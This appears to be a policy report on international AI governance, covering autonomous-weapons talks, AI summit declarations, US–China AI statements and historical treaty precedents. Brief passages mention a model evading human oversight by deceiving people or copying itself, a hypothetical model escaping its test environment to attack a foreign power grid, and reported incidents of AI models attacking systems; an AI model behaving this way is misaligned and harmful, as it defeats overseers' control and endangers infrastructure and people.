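| Government | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary guidelines and national controls; proposed five more years of talks |
| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own form of human control |
| Israel | Opposed a timetable for a binding instrument |
| China | Willing to consider a protocol, but has proposed a very narrow ban |
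| India | Called a binding treaty premature before the conference |
| Majority | Wanted a binding protocol and a deadline |

The American and Russian positions differed but led to a similar result. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans also mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but they remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

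Democracies and autocracies were on both sides, so political values do not explain these positions well. Two EU diplomats named six governments that resisted binding rules alongside Russia: the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. At least five of those six are democracies. China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support or willingness for a protocol, according to Bot Mutiny. Cuba and Venezuela sponsored a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons together with Austria and New Zealand, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records.

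Military interest fits the governments' positions better. The United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, Turkey exports armed drones, South Korea faces a much larger army across its border, and Russia is using drones in a war. The seven governments that wanted a treaty within a year are not leading developers of military AI, and one of them, Panama, has no army. Russia also argued on military grounds in September, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions.

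This explanation also has exceptions. One is China, which is among the largest developers of autonomous weapons. Another is Ukraine, which depends on drones for its survival and is developing autonomous ones, yet supported a protocol. Ukraine may have valued its European allies' goodwill more than its freedom to build weapons, or judged that a treaty would not bind it during the war.

The positions of France and Germany are hard to classify. In October they joined some 50 states in calling for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A month later the Guardian listed both among the countries that resisted binding rules. Politico reported more precisely that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument". Both have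 large arms industries and seem to have become more cautious as the decision approached, though they may have been looking for wording that the US could accept.

The consensus rule makes statements of support harder to interpret. A government that expected Russia to block negotiations could safely say it was willing to negotiate and let Russia take the blame. Iran's and China's willingness is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if their votes could have decided the outcome. Russia's refusal is much stronger evidence, because Russia accepted the blame and the diplomatic trouble.

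The pattern is discouraging for a frontier safety threshold, because the states with the most capable weapons programmes were generally the least willing to be bound, and frontier AI developers are even more concentrated in a few countries than those programmes are. But the comparison is imperfect, because a limit on autonomous weapons takes away a tool armies already use, while some frontier safety rules, such as testing a model before release, would restrict armies much less. Training computation is also easier to measure than human control over a weapon.

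### China's ban on a weapon that hardly anyone wants

China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and lists five characteristics of the unacceptable kind. Analysts usually read the paper as saying that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, which would let a designer avoid the category by changing any one of them.

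| Characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | How a weapon could avoid it |
|---|---|
| It carries enough force to kill | Use it only to jam or disable equipment |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Let an operator intervene at some stage |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Fit an off switch |
| It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets | Program it to look for tanks |
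| It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Fix the software before launch |

Suppose an army sends 500 drones to search a large area for armoured vehicles and attack any they find. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but the software does not change and the drones will return if an officer recalls them. The expert group's draft would cover these drones and require their commander to limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would be acceptable under China's definition because someone can stop them and they do not attack everything.

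The two texts differ most clearly on the off switch. In the group's draft, it is one of several safeguards an autonomous weapon should have, whereas in China's paper, having one is enough to exempt a weapon from the ban.

The weapons still covered by the ban are of little use to an army. A weapon that attacks regardless of its target is already illegal, and few commanders would want one they could not stop. China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. The other great powers could probably accept such a ban too, and it would reflect a real shared interest, since none of them wants a machine that might attack its own side. It would be a very shallow agreement in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

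More charitably, China may have wanted to begin with the worst case and add to it later. Its paper presents its list as open to additions and also asks states to keep acceptable weapons under human control. In September 2026 China joined the consensus on the group's much broader definition, and told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies. But that definition was provisional and created no duties, so accepting it does not show that China would accept an equally broad ban.

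A government could use the same method on frontier models. It might propose a strict limit on any AI system that both improves itself without supervision and can't be shut down by anyone, then point out that none of its developers has such a system.

### An empty agreement or a first mandate to draft

The ICRC regretted the outcome of the review conference, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Løvold considers it a non-committal process in which Russia and the United States can each veto any move towards binding rules. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

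Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the talks, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The mandate lacks the verb, legal form and content that the majority had asked for, but it goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which required the experts only to formulate elements of an instrument. They now have to produce the instrument itself by 2028. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reported that the previous review conference, in December 2021, also ended without binding controls. Governments have since that conference agreed on a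 definition and a list of safeguards, although the list is weaker than it was in December 2025.

The pessimists have the better case on rules. Seven years after accepting the principles, the parties have accepted no new duty, and the two most powerful opponents have not said they would accept one. The optimists are right that the process has narrowed the subject. Negotiators who began with "human responsibility" can now argue about duration, area and types of target, the terms a rule would need. The principles may have helped with that, but they did not reduce opposition to binding rules.

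The failure was partly due to the forum's voting rules. With majority voting, the conference would very likely have approved negotiations, since Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The failure is therefore much better evidence of what Russia and the United States would accept than of what most governments want.

### The General Assembly and a treaty outside the CCW

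The UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The first resolution passed by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the second by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both, India voted against the first, and China abstained both times. The United States supported both but voted against the 2025 resolution. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

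Support has thus remained broad even though the United States changed sides. The fall from 163 states in New York to 98 in Geneva is weak evidence that governments retreat when a text becomes more serious, because the Assembly has 193 members and the CCW only 128 parties. If all 98 states are parties, support fell fairly little as a share of membership, from about 84% to 77%. The American vote also changed more than American policy did, because the Biden administration supported the first two resolutions but, like its successor, opposed a binding treaty.

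Supporters could use the Assembly to start negotiations, or organise them independently. Before the conference Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process". She had in mind the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The cluster munitions treaty has a similar history. In 2006 Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and the Holy See asked the CCW to negotiate on cluster munitions, in the United Nations' *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006). The first four were also among the seven sponsors of 2026. The CCW did not agree, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and they had a treaty by 2008.

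A treaty of this kind can be strict because its opponents do not take part in negotiating it. Its supporters argue that it also affects states that do not join, by making a weapon shameful to use and risky for manufacturers to invest in. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it.

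Autonomous weapons would put the same strain on a treaty, probably sooner, because an army that gave them up might face an enemy whose drones react faster than its own. Rauf expects that whether the majority leaves the CCW will depend on what the experts produce in 2027 and 2028. If the majority leaves, it could probably agree on a real limit on autonomy, but it would not apply to the countries that build most of the weapons.

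## AI summits and US–China statements: who signs which wording

In Geneva, governments argued for a week over the wording of one mandate. Since 2023 they have also signed or refused a series of similar texts, some more specific than others, at international AI summits. If support depends on vagueness, we would expect governments to sign the vague texts and refuse the specific ones. China's record at the summits fits that prediction closely, but the US record hardly fits it.

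### Seven summit texts

Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, signed its declaration. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to address them. They also accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", qualifiers that G20 ministers used again in 2026.

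The next summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a frontier safety threshold. Ministers agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe if nobody reduced them. Their two examples were a model that could "meaningfully" help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Whether a model helps a chemist make a nerve agent would at least be a narrower question for two governments to settle than whether it is "safe".

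The ministers still set no threshold, did not define a test for "meaningfully", and did not require anyone to stop at any level of risk. They hoped to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit's statement contained no thresholds. Companies at Seoul promised to set their own thresholds.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul ministerial statement. The official list of signatories includes the United States and Saudi Arabia but not China, which took part in the ministers' session.

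A separate series of summits deals with military AI. About 60 governments signed a short call to action at The Hague in February 2023. Sixty-one endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, and 35 endorsed "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Summit | Most specific commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Develop national strategies and principles for military AI | Signed | Signed |
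| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify shared risks from frontier models and develop national policies | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Work on identifying thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Share knowledge about AI's effects on jobs and energy use | Did not sign | Signed |
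| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Assess risks, test systems and set clear chains of command | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Take part in voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and good practice | Signed | Signed |

The table leaves out the Seoul Declaration because China was not part of the leaders' session. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the declaration at that session, the day before the ministers' statement.

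### Does support fall as wording hardens?

The two Seoul texts and the A Coruña text are the most specific of the seven. China signed none of these three but signed the other four, which are looser. If it had picked four texts at random, the chance of picking those four would have been 1 in 35.

That figure overstates the evidence. Anyone who sorts the texts now already knows who signed them, and reclassifying one text changes the result considerably. If the call to action from The Hague also counted as specific, China would have signed all three loose texts and one of the four specific ones, and the chance of a pattern at least that strong would rise to 4 in 35, or about 11%. China's decisions are also not independent, because a government that has declined one text in a series has a reason to decline the next.

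The United States signed three of the four loose texts and two of the three specific ones, so the change of president explains its record better than the wording does. Joe Biden's administration signed all four texts that came up during his term, including both specific Seoul texts, while Donald Trump's administration has signed one of three.

The Paris statement required almost nothing of its signatories, so the Trump administration's refusal to sign had little to do with precision. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Press accounts also reported American unease about the statement's language on multilateral cooperation and "inclusive" AI. Biden had joined the Seoul Declaration, which has "inclusive" in its title. An administration can therefore object to a word its predecessor accepted, and a vaguer Paris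 text that kept "inclusive" would probably not have won Trump's signature.

Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, but for nearly the opposite reason, which shows that a text can lose signatures by being too vague. Its government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

The best comparison comes from February 2026, when the same US and Chinese administrations considered a specific text and a loose one within about two weeks. Both refused the specific text, which was on military AI, in A Coruña, and both endorsed the loose declaration in New Delhi. The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration, presumably because it saw no such governance in it. A change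 of government can't explain the different decisions, but the difference in subject might, because the New Delhi declaration was mostly about economic development and both governments may guard their military freedom however a text is worded.

The host's alliances don't explain China's refusals very well. Two of the three came at summits in South Korea, an American ally. But Britain co-hosted the first of those, six months after obtaining China's signature at Bletchley, and Spain, which hosted the third, has fairly good relations with Beijing.

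The organisers did not invite Russia to Bletchley or The Hague, so the lack of a Russian signature there is not a refusal. Differences in who was invited also make totals hard to compare. At the Seoul military summit, 61 of about 96 governments (64%) endorsed the text, and at A Coruña 35 of 85 (41%) did. The fall is consistent with firmer wording reducing support, but by then the United States had also stopped endorsing the texts and was quarrelling with its European allies over other matters.

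Seven texts and two governments are too few to separate the effects of wording, subject, host and administration. A host could test the effect of wording much better by offering an optional article alongside the main text, as the Convention against Torture does. If some governments signed the main text but refused an optional commitment to publish their thresholds, for example, the difference would show what they were unwilling to accept, because the host, date and subject would be the same for both.

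### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

After Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the best counterexample to the idea that rivals agree only on undefined words. The statement is narrow, and a computer system launching a nuclear weapon without an order from a person would clearly breach it.

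Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data, reports a 95% probability of incoming missiles and recommends a strike. The president has six minutes, cannot check the data and approves the recommendation. The government has kept to the statement because a human made the decision, even though software did nearly all of the assessment of whether the attack was real.

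The Seoul blueprint of September 2024 would have covered that case better, because it called for human control over actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing it. China declined to endorse the blueprint, then accepted the narrower sentence in Lima two months later. It may have preferred to deal with Washington directly, but the narrower scope of the Lima sentence is also a plausible reason.

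For the United States, the Lima statement repeated existing policy. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision, which goes further than the Lima statement. Britain and France had made similar promises. China had not, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do so. The commitment was therefore new for China, but China probably did not have to change its practice. The Communist Party keeps tight control of the nuclear forces, and a government that promises never to use nuclear weapons first has less need to launch instantly.

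Neither government can inspect the other's command system, and the Lima statement provides no means of verification. A government secretly automating its launch procedures could have agreed to the same sentence. So the statement, like the numerical limits in SALT II, is fairly precise but not deep.

The statement probably reflects a shared interest, since neither government wants software to start a nuclear war. It also shows that the two can agree on an outcome to avoid without settling their political differences, as Sunstein's account would suggest. But it is weak evidence that they would accept a rule that required them to give something up. A comparable statement about frontier models might require a person to approve every new release, which is how developers already work.

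### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi began discussing AI seriously at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that talks planned for September would be the two governments' first on AI under the Trump administration.

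The Beijing summit also produced an early example of the two governments using the same words with different meanings. Both described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, China gave the phrase a broader political meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits". An American official could see tighter controls on chip exports as compatible with stability, while a Chinese official could call them a breach.

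On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump played down the chance of new rules. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi, by contrast, spoke that day of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to the official account that Yicai published, he also said that the two countries should each develop their strengths and not guard against each other, which was probably a complaint about American limits on chip sales.

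The written outcome was a modest but concrete one, a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published its version in a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's version is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | White House | China |
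|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

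The two accounts match almost word for word on the purpose and the channel. Officials had evidently agreed on a text, as they had before Lima, and each side was willing to publish it. This is much better evidence of agreement than two leaders praising the same goal in separate speeches.

The disagreement over the name is mostly comic, but it could create a loophole. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he argues that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China's list uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence in both Chinese and English. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could therefore argue that the model involved was not superintelligent, so no "SI incident" had occurred. This is unlikely because officials on both sides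 seem to treat the terms as synonyms, but they have not put that in writing.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That is slightly more than the published agreement, since the AI item in China's own list promises only to exchange views and establish the channel.

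### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November. This time their governments' accounts of AI had very little in common.

The main American claims came a day later, in Washington. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together, Sputnik reported. He gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a military understanding. China's official account is Xinhua's summary of the meeting.

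| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Trump: both leaders agreed to make them jointly | Xi called for communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: both agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, with no reference to the military |
| Autonomous military action | Bessent: both agreed to rule it out for "major" actions | Not mentioned |
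| Cooperation | Bessent: American developers must keep their lead | Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy |

The Chinese summary uses the word "agreed" only for a plan to put "strategic stability" into practice. It records no agreement on AI and presents the remarks on it as the separate views of Xi and Trump. It translates Trump's preferred term into Chinese when reporting his words, but uses "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

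The military understanding from Shenzhen appears in no written statement from either side, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima or the agreement on the channel after Washington, both of which the two governments published. No Chinese denial is known, and China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Official summaries leave things out, and Beijing may accept a point in private that it doesn't want its generals or foreign partners to read.

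What the understanding covers is also unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. If an officer launched 500 drones that chose their own targets for the next two hours, that would satisfy the last version, because a human began the operation, but not the first. Two armed drones that open fire on each other at sea might not count as a major action. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

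Trump's claim about safety rules is vaguer still. In September he had wanted to leave AI where it was. At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he announced an agreement on safety rules. The announcement is poor evidence of what he would accept, because he could announce an unspecified agreement without defending any particular rule to American developers. He may still have changed his mind, perhaps because of recent incidents in which AI models attacked other computer systems.

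Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If so, that is probably why it was easy to accept. A frontier safety threshold could not be separated from competition, because it would limit the models that the two countries are competing to build.

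The Shenzhen accounts best fit the explanation that governments endorse vague principles to improve their reputations without making concessions. Trump could present himself as a peacemaker and Xi could present China as the responsible power, without either needing the other to sign a rule. The two governments may also share an interest, since both have reason to fear losing control of a weapon. They have had little chance to show it, because nobody has published a proposal that would require a concession from either of them. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

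### Why an incident channel may be worth more than a principle

The incident channel from the September summit could help where a principle would be useless, although it does not limit any model. Suppose a model that an American developer is testing escapes its test environment and starts breaking into a Chinese electricity company's computers. Engineers in China can see that the attack comes from American servers, but not whether an American agency ordered it. If Beijing assumes that one did, it may retaliate within hours. Both governments' endorsement of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI will not help anyone determine what happened.

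A phone call from American officials might convince Chinese officials that an attack from an American developer's servers was an accident. A bare assurance would not be enough, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. But the caller could identify the servers, say when the developer would shut them down and advise the targeted company on how to block the intrusion. Chinese officials could check whether the attack stopped at the promised time without inspecting an American laboratory, and if it did, they would have a reason to believe the rest of the message.

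The channel also suits rivals better than most rules do. Each government benefits from receiving warnings, and sending one causes it some embarrassment but doesn't reduce any lead it has in AI. Neither has to accept the other's view of surveillance, free speech or regulation. Officials can easily check whether the other side takes the arrangement seriously by placing a test call and seeing whether someone with authority answers, but they have no similar way to test a government's commitment to trustworthy AI.

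Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) similarly saw value in the summit because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating, even though it produced no major breakthrough.

There are good reasons to doubt the channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. A government can pass on only what it knows, and a developer may discover a problem days late or prefer to keep it quiet. A warning can also help the recipient's spies by revealing which systems a rival's model managed to enter.

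The history of US–China military communication is also discouraging. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two governments did not promise to restore the talks, and direct telephone links between commanders, until November 2023, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). China has treated communication partly as a reward for good relations and withdrawn it in a crisis. In September 2026 the two countries promised a memorandum on military crisis communication, which may help, but they agreed only to conclude it "as soon as possible".

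During the Cold War, by contrast, Washington and Moscow found their hotline most useful when relations were tense. They set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when each worried about what the other's navy was doing.

The two governments could make the AI channel harder to ignore by listing the events that each must report. For example, each might have to report within 24 hours any case in which a frontier model leaves its test environment and reaches a computer network in the other country. This rule would require only notice, so it would not slow any developer's training. Each country could also partly verify the other's compliance, because it might trace an intrusion into its own network and would know whether it had been notified.

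## Earlier agreements that did or did not move from vague aims to numbers

It is too early to tell whether the shared AI principles will lead to numerical limits. Governments have worked for longer on ozone, climate change, nuclear tests, biological weapons and cyberattacks. On each, they endorsed a general aim, and at least some of them also wanted a number or an exact rule. They agreed on binding numbers for ozone and nuclear tests. On climate, they agreed on a temperature goal but not on how to divide the work of meeting it. They never agreed on a number for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

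### Ozone: from "appropriate measures" to percentage cuts

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 deals with the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most ultraviolet sunlight. Its *Article 2*, available on the UN Environment Programme's website, requires governments to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the layer, according to "the means at their disposal and their capabilities". The convention does not limit any chemical.

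During negotiations over the Vienna Convention, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed banning chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals suspected of destroying ozone, from most spray cans. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each proposal would have required little change from its sponsors because it resembled what they had already done at home. Neither side gave way, so they fell back on signing the convention without a limit and agreed to keep negotiating.

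Governments agreed on numbers in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. The protocol, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each party's consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989. It then required cuts to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998.

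The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. Suppose a country consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1.0) and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986. Its baseline was then 140,000 weighted tonnes. From July 1998 it could consume at most half that, 70,000 a year, but it could choose which chemical to cut.

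The figures for the cuts came out of a small, informal meeting in Brussels. UNEP's executive director inserted them all afterwards, according to a footnote in the organisation's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987). The draft is dated two months before the final conference, and its list of chemicals was still in brackets because governments had not agreed on it.

Several things had changed since the convention. In May 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1986 that it would support an international limit, and expected to be able to sell substitutes. American government economists estimated that the cuts would be worth their cost to the United States even if it acted alone. The United States had also banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before other large producers had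 promised anything, which is good evidence that it had a real interest in limiting CFCs.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out and made it fairly easy to join. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each cut by ten years. Another clause accommodated the Soviet Union's five-year plan by letting governments count factories that were already under construction and provided for in national law. Parties could also tighten the cuts later by a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their total consumption, and the decision would bind even those who had voted against it. The talks on autonomous weapons have no such rule, so one government can block any decision.

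The parties used this power in 1990 to agree on a complete phase-out of CFCs. China and India, which had not signed in 1987, joined in 1991 and 1992, after the other parties agreed to help pay for substitutes. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and legal production of CFCs has almost ended.

The Montreal Protocol relied on governments to report their own figures, but scientists could check the total by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

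### Climate: a shared number without shared duties

The 1992 UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system but does not define "dangerous". A low-lying island state could take it to mean 1 °C of warming and an oil exporter could take it to mean 3 °C, so both could sign.

Governments first tried to add numbers by limiting emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries accepted binding targets averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. The targets were exact but covered too little of the world's emissions. China and India had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions but exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it but later withdrew.

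In 2010, 18 years after the climate convention, governments adopted a goal of keeping warming below 2 °C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 tightened this to "well below" 2 °C and added an aim to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. These numbers gave the convention's word "dangerous" a rough meaning, but they did not specify what any country had to do.

The temperature goal leaves open how to divide emissions among countries. Suppose scientists estimate that the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still meet the goal. Governments could share that amount in proportion to each country's population or its current emissions.

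| Country | Share by population (billion tonnes) | Share by current emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 40 | about 120 |
| China | about 170 | about 310 |
| India | about 180 | about 80 |

India would get more than twice as much under the first rule as under the second, while the United States would get a third as much. All three governments could endorse the goal of 2 °C and still disagree about nearly everything it requires of them. Negotiators in Paris avoided this disagreement by letting each country choose its own target. On the last day, the United States had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence on rich countries' targets, because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

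Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than in 1990. A UN assessment in 2025 estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, down from over 3 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The agreement may have contributed to that improvement, but cheap solar panels and batteries would have helped even without it. The United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026.

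Rival governments might make a similar deal on AI. For example, they could agree that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe should stay below one in a million. That would look like a frontier safety threshold, but developers could not tell from it when to stop, and governments would still have to agree on how to estimate the risk and whose models to restrict first. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is much less ambitious, but a developer can tell roughly when its model has crossed it.

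### Nuclear testing: a number in five weeks and a treaty in sixteen years

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Of the five cases, this treaty is the best evidence that ideological enemies can agree on a number.

In their 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States and the Soviet Union had already made a general pledge to seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. In March 1974 their foreign ministers agreed in principle to ban tests above some limit, but did not set the limit. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two sides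 then wrote the treaty in Moscow in five weeks.

The delegations left the choice of number to their leaders, who settled on 150 kilotons at their summit. The Americans had leaned towards a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, with diplomats wanting a lower limit and defence officials a higher one, while the Soviet side had preferred to ban all tests. No scientific finding made 150 better than 140 or 160. Each side worried about the other's ability to develop new warheads, and explosive power was only a proxy for that, much as computing power is a proxy for an AI model's capabilities.

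The limit ruled out tests of a kind that were already taking place. By Ifft's count, the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, including three of at least 1.5 megatons. But very large tests were becoming less useful, and American ones were shaking buildings in Las Vegas, so the limit was probably not very hard for either side to accept.

The negotiators' main difficulty was an exception for peaceful uses. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to put out burning oil wells and hoped to dig a canal with them. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* notes that devices for such work use essentially the same technology as weapons. A rule based on purpose would have led to disputes, so the two governments instead declared their weapons test sites and treated any explosion inside them as a weapons test. A separate treaty in 1976 set the same 150-kiloton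 limit for each individual explosion elsewhere.

They also allowed for mistakes, because even a bomb's designers could not predict its power exactly. Under a side understanding, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation but could lead to consultations. A limit on training computation might need a similar allowance for developers who miscount.

Verification took much longer. Each side estimated the power of the other's tests from seismic waves, whose strength also depends on the local rock. If American analysts put a Soviet test at 160 kilotons, and the true figure could be 1.5 times higher or lower, the test could have been anywhere from about 107 to 240 kilotons, a range that included both compliance and cheating. To narrow this range, the two governments had agreed to exchange data on the geology of their sites and the power of past tests, but only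 once they ratified the treaty.

They did not ratify it. American newspapers published leaked claims of Soviet cheating, which scientists could neither prove nor refute. Distrust had delayed the exchange of data that might have reduced the suspicion. British seismologists estimated lower yields because they allowed better for the hard rock at the Soviet site, and after years of dispute experts accepted that the British were right. Ifft adds that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever broke the limit.

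Both governments nevertheless announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit. In 1988, after Mikhail Gorbachev had become more open to inspection, each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, using a cable that was placed in a nearby hole and crushed by the shock wave. In June 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspections for tests above 35. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

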